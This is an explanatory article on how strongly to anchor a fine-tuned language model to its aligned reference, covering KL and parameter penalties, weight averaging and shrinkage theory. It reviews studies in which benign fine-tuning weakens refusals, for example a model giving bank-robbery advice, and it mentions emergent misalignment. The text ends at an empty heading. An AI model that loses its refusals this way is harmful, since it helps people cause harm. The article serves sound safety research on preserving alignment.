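# How Strongly to Anchor a Fine-Tuned Model to Its Aligned Reference

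## What anchoring is and why adapted models drift

Developers train large language models in stages. An early stage teaches a model to predict text, and later ones teach it to follow instructions, answer truthfully and refuse dangerous requests. A model that has completed these stages is considered *aligned*, at least roughly. Many aligned models then go through *adaptation*, which is further training on a new task or domain, such as tax questions or one firm's support tickets. Adaptation changes the same weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's output) that aligned behaviour depends on, and it can unintentionally damage that behaviour. Any change in aligned behaviour, for better or worse, is called *drift*.

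*Anchoring* means keeping the adapted model close to the *aligned reference model* it started from. Some methods penalise movement away from the reference during training, while others mix the reference weights back in afterwards. Both require choosing an *anchoring strength*. The aligned behaviour may weaken if the anchor is too weak, and the model may never learn the new task if it is too strong.

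### A company fine-tunes a model

A company that wants an assistant to answer in its own style might send a provider a file of ordinary instructions with good answers, which the provider uses to train an aligned model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in this way on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before the training, the model declined to explain how to rob a bank. Afterwards, although no training example presented robbing banks as acceptable, its answer opened with advice on researching the bank's security.

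Cao and colleagues repeated the training on three instruction-style datasets, with three random seeds each. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%. Training of the same length on maths word problems or medical exam questions left it between 0.3% and 1.4%. But the same maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points in another model, OLMo-2-13B. Runs that differed only in their seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and 26 points apart in the worst case, so safety results from one run may not hold for a model retrained with a new seed.

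Researchers have known about the problem since 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two aligned chat models of the day for a single pass over benign data. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score went up every time:

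| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, and both results were well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also named regularised fine-tuning, or anchoring, as a possible defence but did not test it.

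Refusal is the easiest behaviour to count, but Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured fifteen aspects of alignment in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* and found drift well beyond refusals, in both directions. These findings all concern benign data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can produce broad bad behaviour, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

### Supervised training, reinforcement learning and LoRA

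The company in the example used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Write π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x. SFT adjusts θ to minimise

L_task(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ],

averaged over the prompts and answers in the dataset. Since a model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the loss is a sum over tokens, and each token of the given answer pulls on the weights.

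*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model without written answers to imitate. The model makes its own attempts, an automatic check scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives mathematics and code as the usual cases, because a program can check both.

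Either kind of training can update every weight or use *LoRA*, which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to each matrix it adapts. LoRA replaces a matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. The width of B, called the *rank*, limits the number of directions in which the matrix can change. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it has about 131,000.

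That restriction does not prevent drift, since the 34–59% above came from rank-16 LoRA runs. Full fine-tuning of the same model on the same three datasets gave 54–84%, but Cao and colleagues used a different learning rate for it, so the difference can't be attributed to rank alone. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA softens the early collapse of refusal, but less so as the training data grow.

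### Measuring the distance between two models

Anchoring needs a measure of how far two models have moved apart. One option is the plain distance between their weights. Another is the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities they give to possible outputs:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) ).

Take one harmful request and only two outcomes. The reference refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. The adapted model refuses with probability 0.60 and complies with probability 0.40. Then

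KL(reference ‖ adapted) = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.40) ≈ 0.46

KL(adapted ‖ reference) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.99) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.01) ≈ 1.18

The two directions of KL divergence differ because each weights the outcomes by a different model's probabilities. KL(adapted ‖ reference) is larger here because the adapted model often does something that the reference almost never does. If the adapted model instead refused every time, KL(adapted ‖ reference) would fall to about 0.01, while KL(reference ‖ adapted) would become infinite, because the adapted model would give zero probability to an outcome that the reference occasionally produces.

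*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) calls KL(adapted ‖ reference) *mode-seeking* because it concentrates the adapted model on outputs that are already highly probable under the reference. KL(reference ‖ adapted) is *support-covering* because it pushes the adapted model to keep some probability on every output the reference might produce.

### Why training on one thing changes another

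It is not obvious that a lesson about writing polite emails should touch bank robbery at all. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives the connection from a single training step. Training on an example u moves the weights by −η∇L(u), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(u) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on u rises fastest. For a small step, the log-probabilities that the model gives on some other input o change by approximately

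Δ log p(o) ≈ −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u).

G(u) is the gap between the model's current prediction on u and the answer in the training data, so training on an example the model already gets right changes little. A(o) adjusts for the model's current prediction on o. K(o, u) measures how far the predictions on u and o depend on the same weights in the same way. If their gradients are at right angles, K is zero and training on u doesn't change the prediction on o. Otherwise, it does. In a classifier of handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for a 0.

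*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies this formula to the first token of a language model's answer, on the grounds that later tokens depend heavily on it. That may explain the Alpaca result. Each Alpaca example trains the model to start doing what the user asked, and "provide instructions on how to rob a bank" has the form of an Alpaca instruction. A maths word problem looks much less like that request. This explanation is conjecture, but it would fit the difference between datasets in Llama.

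In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned models with their unaligned versions on harmful material and found that the KL divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. They also forced an unaligned Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. If safety training mostly changes how answers open, later training that changes those openings can undo it quickly. However, their direct measurements of fine-tuning used harmful examples, so applying this explanation to benign data is an extrapolation.

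There is a respectable argument that none of this should matter. Safety seems to depend on a small number of directions in a space with billions of dimensions, and a random update would almost entirely miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, set out that argument and then explain why it fails: training updates are not random, and the landscape they cross is not flat. A task gradient may overlap with the sensitive directions from the start, and then the damage begins at once. Or it may begin almost perpendicular to them and turn. If g is the task gradient at the reference, then after training for a time t the weights have moved by roughly

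−t g + (t²/2)(∇g)g.

The first term can miss the sensitive directions, but the second, which comes from the curvature of the task loss, points into them. Under the paper's assumptions, the harm then grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, so it would be hard to notice at first and then look like a sudden failure.

The experiments support only part of this theory. Sensitivity did concentrate in a few directions, and under full fine-tuning a measure of overlap mostly distinguished dangerous datasets from safe ones. The measure did not work for LoRA, and the experiments do not test the fourth-power law. Springer and colleagues also write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but their own results do not fully support this, and the effect of the same dataset varied by model. LoRA training on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63 on a scale from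 1 to 5, while Llama-3.2-3B's score went from 1.11 to 1.10.

Researchers also disagree about what breaks. One common account is that a minority of benign examples do the damage because their gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues found comparable damage whether they trained on the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones or a random set. Across their experiments, 100 benign examples could push the success rate of harmful requests as high as 85.7%. They think the model still recognises harm, but training disrupts the link between recognising it and refusing. A fixed refusal-style opening halved the success rate without any change to the weights, which is hard to explain if the model can no longer recognise harm.

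Cao and colleagues found a compatible result with a different method. They fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal states of each aligned model and applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In every version, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before at the end of the user's request. But in the models whose refusals had weakened, the separation just before the answer begins had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size. Such a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including an "elastic" return toward the habits of pre-training. If the damage is this local, pulling the whole model evenly toward its reference is an imprecise way to prevent it.

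### Three ways to pull a model back

Let θ₀ stand for the weights of the reference and θ̂ for the weights that training reaches with no anchor. In their simplest forms the three anchors are:

| Anchor | Formula | Zero strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight average | θ = wθ₀ + (1−w)θ̂ | w = 0: the adapted model, unchanged | w = 1: the reference, with nothing learned |
| Parameter penalty | minimise L_task(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖² | λ = 0: ordinary fine-tuning | λ → ∞: the weights stay at θ₀ |
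| KL penalty on outputs | minimise L_task(θ) + λ KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ₀) | λ = 0: ordinary fine-tuning | λ → ∞: outputs match the reference wherever the penalty applies |

In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the task loss, and the coefficient is usually written β. Cho and colleagues give the RLVR objective as maximising the expected reward minus β KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ₀).

Averaging happens after training and needs only the two sets of weights, so a developer can try many values of w without training again. Both penalties act during training, so each new strength requires a new run. Even at zero strength, a low learning rate, a short run or a low LoRA rank keeps the model near its starting point, though none of these appears in the formulas.

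At full strength, a parameter penalty or parameter averaging gives back the reference model, so behaviour on every input is the same as before fine-tuning. A KL penalty, even at full strength, compares outputs only on particular prompts. If the company measures it only on its own support tickets, it does not directly restrain the model's answer to a question about bank robbery.

### Two losses and one strength

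*Task loss* is error on the job the company is adapting the model to do. *Alignment loss* is error on the behaviour the company wants to keep, mostly on inputs that are not in its data. Springer and colleagues define alignment loss as the average of KL(reference ‖ adapted) over a separate set of inputs on which aligned behaviour matters. In the two-outcome example, the one harmful request contributes 0.46. Task loss can keep falling while alignment loss rises, so a developer who tracks only task loss will not notice the rise.

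Their definition assumes that the reference already behaves perfectly on those inputs. Anchoring relies on the same assumption, which is sometimes false. Ministral-8B, one of the aligned models that Cao and colleagues tested, complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. A strong anchor would preserve that fault. It can also keep the adapted model from learning useful new answers. Cha and Cho point out that a penalty on KL(adapted ‖ reference) grows without limit as the reference's probability for an answer approaches zero, however good the answer is.

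A single setting of w, λ or β therefore has to work for two losses, though the best value may differ between them. It also pulls the model toward the reference's faults as strongly as toward its good habits. This leaves the questions of how strong the pull should be, whether it should act on all the weights, some of them, or the outputs, and on which inputs it should act.

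## The bias-variance theory of shrinking toward a prior

When a model has only one adjustable number, the best strength for the anchor can be calculated exactly. Statisticians use the term *shrinkage* for moving an estimate made from data part of the way toward a value fixed in advance. Shrinkage adds *bias*, the error that remains after averaging the estimates from many fresh samples, but lowers *variance*, the scatter of the estimates from one sample to the next. An anchor has the same two effects, with the aligned reference as the fixed value.

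The theory measures only error on the new task and has no term for the behaviour a developer wants to keep, so the anchoring strength derived from it is optimal only for that task.

### One parameter

Let θ* be the value that would do best on the task if data were unlimited, and let Δ = θ₀ − θ* be the reference's distance from it. Training on a finite dataset gives θ̂ = θ* + e, where the error e averages zero over possible datasets and has variance v. If the developer averages the two values with a share w for the reference, the remaining error is

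wθ₀ + (1−w)θ̂ − θ* = wΔ + (1−w)e.

Now square this and average over datasets. The cross term vanishes because e averages zero, which leaves the *risk*, or expected squared error:

R(w) = w²Δ² + (1−w)²v.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The derivative, 2wΔ² − 2(1−w)v, is zero at

w* = v / (v + Δ²), where the risk is vΔ² / (v + Δ²).

Suppose that Δ² = 1 and v = 4, so the data are noisy and the reference is fairly close. Training without an anchor has a risk of 4, and keeping the reference unchanged has a risk of 1. The best weight on the reference is 4/5 = 0.8, which gives a risk of 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.8. This is lower than either alternative, even though the reference is wrong.

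Small errors in w raise the risk only slightly. The risk exceeds its minimum by (v + Δ²)(w − w*)², so a weight of 0.7 in this example adds only 0.05. Since the risk curve is symmetric around w*, any weight between zero and 2w* gives lower risk than no anchor.

Sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so with ten times the data, v drops to 0.4 and w* to about 0.29. The table continues the calculation and includes results for a developer who tuned w at the start and never changed it.

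| Data | v (risk with no anchor) | Best w | Risk at best w | Risk at fixed w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10× | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 100× | 0.04 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.64 |
| 1,000× | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.64 |

With a fixed weight, the error levels off at 0.64, the squared bias w²Δ², however much data is added. With six times the original data, the error is the same with the fixed anchor as with no anchor. Beyond that point, the anchor makes the model worse at its task.

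According to the formula for w*, a developer should anchor less when there is more data, when the data is less noisy, or when the task's optimum lies further from the reference. The last condition may be the hardest to act on, because nobody knows Δ² before training.

Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, derive the same weight for firms that run online experiments and want to borrow from an earlier experiment on a slightly different product change. In their version, the earlier result has its own sampling variance V, so the best weight becomes v/(Δ² + v + V). Borrowing with this weight lowers the risk by v²/(Δ² + v + V), which is positive no matter how biased the earlier experiment was.

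So a little anchoring always helps if the developer knows the biases and variances exactly, but the gain can be small. With v = 4 and a distant reference at Δ² = 100, the best anchoring weight is under 0.04 and lowers the risk only from 4 to 3.85. A weight of 0.8 would raise the risk to about 64.

### The reference as a prior belief

Bayesian statistics arrives at the same weight from a different direction. Before seeing any task data, suppose the developer believes that θ* follows a normal distribution centred on θ₀ with variance A. This belief is the *prior*. After the data arrive, the best estimate under squared error is

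[v/(v+A)] θ₀ + [A/(v+A)] θ̂.

It is the same weighted average as before, with A in place of Δ². Δ² describes one task, while A describes how far task optima tend to lie from the reference across the tasks the developer might meet. Choosing a strong anchor amounts to believing that the reference is already nearly right for the task, or that the data are too noisy to show otherwise. But a developer may anchor strongly to keep refusals intact without believing either.

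The same prior turns into a penalty in *ridge regression*. Ordinary ridge regression fits a linear model by least squares and penalises the squared size of its coefficients β, which pulls them toward zero. To pull them toward a reference β₀ instead, minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β − β₀‖²,

where X holds the inputs and y the answers. The solution is

β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λβ₀).

Hedges (2025) points out in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* that this estimate is the most probable β under a normal prior centred on the reference. If the noise in the answers has variance σ² and the prior has variance A, the matching penalty is λ = σ²/A.

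With a single input whose squared values average 1, the solution is a weighted average with w = λ/(n + λ), where n is the number of examples. Noise of variance σ² = 40 and ten examples give v = 4, as in the earlier example. The best penalty is then λ = σ²/Δ² = 40, which gives w = 40/50 = 0.8. With a hundred examples, the best penalty is still 40, but w falls to 40/140, or about 0.29, so the pull toward the reference weakens without any change to the penalty.

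That works only because the formula sums the squared errors over examples, whereas neural-network training usually averages the loss. On an averaged loss the best coefficient is 40/n, so it has to fall from 4 to 0.4 as n grows from 10 to 100. In this model, the last column of the table shows what happens when a developer reuses a small run's coefficient on a larger run. Papers that report a "constant λ" can therefore mean different things, depending on whether they sum or average the loss.

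### When the reference is itself an estimate

Dar, LeJeune and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Common Intuition to Transfer Learning Can Win or Lose*, work out the best strength for a model with d parameters and a reference that also came from finite data. They consider two linear regression tasks:

- The *source task* supplies the reference, which is a least-squares fit to ñ examples with noise variance σ_ξ².
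- The *target task* is the new job, with n examples and noise variance σ_ε².
- The true coefficients of the two tasks differ by a known rotation and by random differences whose squares add up to σ_η² on average.

Their penalty coefficient α is relative to the averaged loss. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, and the target coefficients have no preferred direction either, the best strength is exactly

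α* = σ_ε² / (nC).

C is the average squared error per parameter if one simply used the reference as a guess at the target coefficients. For a source task with comfortably more examples than parameters,

C = σ_η²/d + σ_ξ²/(ñ − d − 1).

The first term measures how different the tasks are, and the second measures how imprecisely the source data determined the reference. They correspond to Δ² and V in the one-parameter formula. A developer should therefore trust a reference less if it is either far from the task or poorly trained, and the two faults are interchangeable in the formula.

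Dar and colleagues then compare this method with ordinary ridge regression, which pulls toward zero. Let b be the average squared length of the target coefficient vector. The best ridge strength has the same form with b/d in place of C, and otherwise the two methods have identical error formulas. The reference is therefore the better anchor when C is less than b/d, which works out as

σ_η² + dσ_ξ² / (|d − ñ| − 1) < b.

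For example, suppose b = 1, σ_η² = 0.5, σ_ξ² = 1 and there are 128 source examples. With 32 parameters, the left side of the condition is 0.5 + 32/95, or about 0.84, and the reference is the better choice. With 100 parameters, the left side is 0.5 + 100/27, or about 4.2, and the reference is a much worse choice, even though the tasks are just as similar.

The source fit caused the failure. As the number of parameters approaches the number of source examples, least squares can just barely match every noisy answer, which makes its coefficients highly unstable. In the paper's simulations, with 64 target and 128 source examples, shrinking toward the fit from a closely related task beat ridge regression at nearly every model size except around 128 parameters. At 127, 128 or 129 parameters, the expected error is infinite for any positive shrinkage strength, so tuning the strength can't make this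 reference useful.

Boharon and Dar (2026), in *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models*, explain that when there are more parameters than source examples, the usual least-squares solution is too small. On average, it equals the true coefficients multiplied by ñ/d, the ratio of source examples to parameters. Scaling the reference back up reduces this bias but increases the variance, which they then reduce by using several references at once. This correction is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody knows by what factor its learned behaviour falls short, or whether a single factor would describe it.

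More target data should weaken the pull but need not change what to pull toward. Hedges compares the reference with zero as the centre of the penalty, using the same λ for both. In the evenly spread case, which centre is better does not depend on how many target examples there are or how noisy they are, though with many examples the benefit may be too small to notice. With a noise-free and fully determined source, the reference is the better centre exactly when it is closer than zero to the task's true coefficients. The comparison matters in practice because ordinary weight decay pulls a network's weights toward zero.

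The same formula for α* also holds for other known linear relations between the tasks, and for inputs that vary unevenly, as long as the source task has more examples than parameters. The anchor's benefit is less general. When Dar and colleagues replaced the rotation with a relation that blurs neighbouring coefficients together, pulling toward the reference helped only over a limited range of model sizes, and the best linear method did much better than the anchor in very large models.

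### Does the best strength really fall with more data?

In Dar and colleagues' formula, α* falls as 1/n if the reference stays the same. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, study the case where the source data also grow. They assume that both tasks share the same true coefficients, so the reference's only error is estimation error. The input variances fall off as power laws, with exponent a for the source and b for the target, and the number of source examples grows as n^γ.

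In the regime where combining the datasets beats using either alone, a penalty that achieves the best possible rate, measured against the averaged loss, shrinks as

n^(−b(1−γ)/(b−a)).

With a = 2 and b = 6, as in the paper's simulations, and γ = 0.6, the penalty scales as n^(−0.6). Ten times the target data would then call for a penalty about a quarter as strong, where the 1/n rule would give a tenth. As γ approaches 1, the penalty hardly needs to fall at all. The rule "anchor less with more data" is therefore incomplete, because the right penalty depends on how fast the task data improve relative to the reference. A developer who moves to a better reference along with a larger dataset may have little reason to loosen the anchor.

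The same group trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on educational web text and then on about 2 million to 67 million tokens of Python code. With a fixed budget of web text, starting from the web-trained model gave a lower loss than training on code alone when code was scarce, but the gap gradually closed as the amount of code grew. This fits the theory only loosely, because the experiment tested whether a reference remains useful as task data accumulate but didn't test whether the best penalty falls at the predicted rate. The model is also tiny by current standards.

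*Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) extends the question to any number of tasks learned in sequence with noisy labels, and derives the best regularization strength for that setting. The resulting rule of thumb also worked in simple neural networks. None of these experiments involves an aligned chat model.

### Estimating the weight from data

Every formula so far needs Δ² or a substitute for it, but a developer can't directly measure the distance to an unknown optimum. Could the developer estimate it from the training run?

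With only one parameter, w* can hardly be estimated from the training result. The natural estimate uses how far training moved the parameter, because the squared movement (θ̂ − θ₀)² averages Δ² + v, the denominator of w*. In the first example that average is 5. But the movement has a mean of 1 (in one direction or the other) and a standard deviation of 2. Taking the mean as positive, the movement can be anywhere from −3 to 5 within two standard deviations, so its square can be anywhere from 0 to 25. Dividing v = 4 by this square could give a weight of 0.16, or one far above 1.

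With many parameters, the individual accidents average out. This is the idea behind the James–Stein estimator, which Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* sets it out for N unknown numbers, each measured once with independent noise of variance 1. Let S be the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the point to shrink toward. The estimator gives that point a weight of

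w = (N − 2) / S.

If N is at least 3, the estimator's total expected squared error is lower than that of the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. This holds even if the chosen point is a bad guess, because S is then large, the weight falls close to zero, and the estimates stay close to the raw measurements. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, recalls that the shocking part was that the error is always lower, because two centuries of statistical practice had relied on the raw estimates.

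Under the normal prior, (N − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of the ideal weight 1/(A + 1). Using this estimate instead of the ideal weight multiplies the average risk by 1 + 2/(N·A). When A = 1, that is an increase of 20% for ten parameters and 0.2% for a thousand. This formula assumes that the noise in each parameter is independent and of known size, and neither is true of a fine-tuned network. If both were true, estimating a single shared weight for a model with billions of parameters would add almost no risk.

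Shrinkage can lower the total error while raising the error of an individual estimate. The chapter describes a simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one outlier at 4. Shrinking toward zero cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved all nine ordinary cases, but it nearly doubled the outlier's error, from 1.08 to 2.04. Similarly, a uniform pull toward the reference would hurt performance on a task that requires a large change in a few parameters and almost none elsewhere, because it shrinks the necessary changes by the same proportion as the rest.

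Part of the trouble comes from the normal prior, which treats very large changes as nearly impossible. Efron illustrates this with a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in cancer patients and healthy people. The James–Stein rule multiplies every measured difference by 0.224, so a measurement of 4 shrinks to about 0.9. A more flexible method doesn't assume a normal prior or estimate the prior, but works from the overall distribution of the 6,033 measurements. It shrinks the same measurement only to 2.56, because it can adapt when most genes show no difference and a few show a large one. A squared penalty on the weights implies a normal prior, whether or not the developer believes in it.

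James–Stein estimation offers no guarantee for any single quantity, which is the case that interests Zhang and colleagues. Because they estimate the weights from one part of the new data (the pilot sample) and apply them to the rest, borrowing from past experiments is no longer guaranteed to help. They also analyze the case of many past experiments, each with its own estimated weight. If the biases of those experiments are widely scattered, the weights can make the combination match the pilot result, including its noise. In the extreme case, the final error equals the variance of the pilot estimate. With half of the new data in the pilot sample, that is twice the error of ignoring the past experiments.

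They suggest either estimating one pooled bias instead of a separate one for each experiment, or borrowing only when a statistical test indicates that the bias is small. Fitting many anchoring strengths to one small dataset would run a comparable risk. That is a reason not to give each direction its own strength without independent justification, and it makes separate validation data valuable even for setting a single strength.

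### What each anchor actually shrinks

A penalty, a weight average and a short training run all leave the model somewhere between θ₀ and θ̂, but at different points when the model has many parameters.

The difference depends on the *curvature* h of the task loss. Near its minimum θ̂, the loss along a given direction is roughly ½h(θ − θ̂)². The task data determine the parameter well when h is large, but many values fit the data about equally well when h is small. To compare anchors, we calculate the fraction of the movement from θ₀ to θ̂ that remains under each one.

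**Penalty.** Minimising ½h(θ − θ̂)² + ½λ(θ − θ₀)² gives h(θ − θ̂) + λ(θ − θ₀) = 0. The surviving fraction is h/(h + λ). (Because of the ½, λ is twice the coefficient in the plain formula λ‖θ − θ₀‖².)

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to θ̂ by 1 − ηh, so stopping early, after t steps, covers a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^t of the initial distance.

**Averaging.** The fraction is 1 − w, regardless of h.

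A penalty with λ = 1 keeps 0.91 of the movement in a steep direction (h = 10) and 0.09 in a flat one (h = 0.1). An average with w = 0.5 keeps half of the movement in each.

The penalty's unequal treatment of directions usually helps on the task. In linear regression the sampling variance along a direction is σ²/(nh), so training mostly learns noise in flat directions, where h is small. Substituting this variance for v in the formula for w* gives a best weight of λ/(h + λ), with λ = σ²/(nΔ²), which is exactly the weight the penalty produces. So if the reference is equally far from the optimum in every direction, a single coefficient shrinks each direction by its ideal amount.

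The last column below shows the effect on task loss, calculated as curvature times expected squared error, summed over both directions. We assume σ²/n = 1 and Δ² = 1 in each direction.

| Anchor | Movement kept, h = 10 | Movement kept, h = 0.1 | Excess task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Early stopping, η = 0.05, t = 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
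| Averaging, w = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.03 |
| Averaging, best w (0.17) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

An equal-weight average does worse than no anchor because it discards half of what the data firmly established in the steep direction. The best average recovers only a third of the penalty's improvement. The example favours the penalty, because the distances are equal and λ is exactly right.

When the distances are unequal, the risk under a single λ can have two dips. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, show that the best penalty strength for a direction depends on the noise, the number of examples and the squared distance, but not on the curvature. They shrink toward zero, so the distance is the size of the true coefficient. In their two-direction example, the true coefficients are 1.5 and 10, so the best strengths differ by a factor of 44. As the penalty weakens,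 the risk falls, rises and then falls again. They found the same double dip in image classifiers. A developer who tries only a few neighbouring strengths could settle in the shallower dip and miss the deeper one.

Early stopping looks like a penalty in the table, and people often treat the two as equivalent. Hedges makes a version of this argument, that a short fine-tuning run stays near its starting point and so approximates a penalty on distance. Yilmaz and Heckel give the exact condition: to reproduce t steps of gradient descent, a direction with curvature h needs a penalty of

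λ = h / (1 − (1 − ηh)^t) − h.

For the run in the table, that is 0.95 in the flat direction and about 0.00001 in the steep one. The approximation is good in directions that the data constrain weakly, but a short run barely anchors the model in directions that they constrain strongly.

Early stopping and a penalty have the same effect in directions with no curvature. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions a *frozen subspace* because gradient descent in a linear model never moves the weights along them. A model with more parameters than training examples always has such directions. Advani and Saxe also find that the best stopping time grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so cleaner data justify longer training. This is the earlier prediction about noise, with training time in the role of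 w.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, extend the analysis to transformers. Their stopping rule depends on the noise in the task data and the distance between the pretrained function and the target function, the same two quantities that w* depends on. They assume a network so wide that it behaves almost linearly throughout fine-tuning. Real fine-tuning may not meet this assumption, and a fixed quadratic leaves out the curvature effect that Springer and colleagues describe, where the task gradient turns toward sensitive directions during training.

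Still, the quadratic model shows what kind of damage each anchor could prevent. A penalty or a short training run protects behaviour that depends on directions the task data hardly constrain. If refusing dangerous requests depends on a steep direction, both allow nearly all of the change. Averaging at w = 0.5 reverses half of that change but causes the extra task loss shown in the table.

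## Why the best strength for the task is not the best for values

The formulas so far give the strength that minimises error on inputs like those in the task data, such as a company's support tickets. These tickets rarely include harmful requests, such as asking for help to rob a bank, so the strength that works best on them can be much too weak to preserve the model's refusals. A strength high enough to preserve refusals can stop the model from learning to answer tickets.

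### What task data reveal about values

Ten thousand support tickets provide plenty of evidence about how to answer a ticket, but almost none about whether the reference was right to refuse the bank robber. In the one-parameter formula w* = v/(v + Δ²), a lack of evidence corresponds to a very large v, which pushes w* toward 1. The Bayesian version gives the same answer, because irrelevant data leave a belief at its prior. For requests like the bank robber's, the best available guess about the right behaviour is whatever the reference does.

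Fine-tuning also changes the model's behaviour on inputs outside the task. Part of this change is noise, which depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. The rest is spillover, where what the model learns from the task carries over to inputs where it doesn't belong. For example, training a model to do what users ask can weaken its refusals. More data should reduce the noise, because chance differences between examples average out, but it should not reduce spillover, because every new example teaches the model the same thing.

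Some evidence suggests spillover. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 100 Alpaca examples, its compliance with harmful requests fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8%. Spillover would cause more damage as the dataset grows, but the larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

### One weight for two directions

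Suppose a model has two parameters. Parameter A governs the new task, and the reference is wrong about it, with Δ² = 9. Parameter B governs refusals, and the reference is exactly right, so Δ² = 0. Training scatters both around their correct values with variance v = 1. If the reference has a share w in the average, the expected squared errors are

A: 9w² + (1−w)²

B: (1−w)².

With a separate weight for each parameter, the best choices are 0.1 for A and 1 for B. The error is then 0.9 for A and zero for B, for a total of 0.9. With one shared weight, the lowest total error is 1.64, at w = 2/11.

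That calculation counts the two errors equally, but a developer may care more about refusals. If B's error counts k times as much as the other, the best shared weight is (1 + k)/(10 + k).

| How much B's error counts | Shared weight | A's error | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Equally | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Ten times | 0.55 | 2.93 | 0.20 |
| A hundred times | 0.92 | 7.59 | 0.007 |

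The first row shows the result of tuning the anchor on the task alone. Without any anchor, B's error would be 1, so the best anchor for the task prevents less than a fifth of the damage to B. Counting B's error ten times reduces it to 0.20 but more than triples A's, because the anchor protects B only by undoing the change that A needed. When B's error counts a hundred times, refusals are almost perfectly preserved, but A's error is most of the way back to the 9 that the reference had before any training.

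If there is spillover, the best weight for the task becomes a worse choice for values as the dataset grows. Suppose training also shifts B by 1 in the same direction every time. With ten times the data, v falls to 0.1, and the best weight for the task falls from 0.1 to 0.011. B's error is then 1.08. With still more data it settles at 1, the full square of the shift, because the noise and the anchor weight both approach zero.

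### When one strength would suit every input

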